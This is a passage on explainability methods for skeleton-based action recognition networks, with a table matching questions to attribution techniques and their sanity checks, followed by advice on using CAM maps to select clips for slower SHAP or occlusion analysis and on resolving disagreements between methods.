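| Would a slight movement of this joint affect the output? | Input gradient | Move the joint slightly and rerun the model |
| Does the prediction depend on this arm's movement? | Occlusion with a realistic replacement | Replace other regions of the same size |
| Does this arm contain enough information to recognise the action? | A new model trained on the arm alone | Repeat the training several times |
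| How did information travel between joints? | A graph explainer that scores walks | Cut the links and rerun the model |

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* recommends Grad-CAM-style methods as a fast first diagnostic, but notes that slower methods are often more faithful. For a skeleton network with a pooled linear head, a researcher can compute CAM for every clip and then use the maps to choose a smaller set for SHAP or occlusion. That set should include clips with unremarkable maps, because choosing only those with bright joints would miss cases in which CAM failed to highlight the evidence the classifier used.

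When two methods disagree, the researcher should check that both explain the same model and the same output before deciding that either is wrong. If one map highlights the wrist and the other highlights the hand, moving each joint separately and rerunning the model can show which joint's coordinates the prediction depends on.
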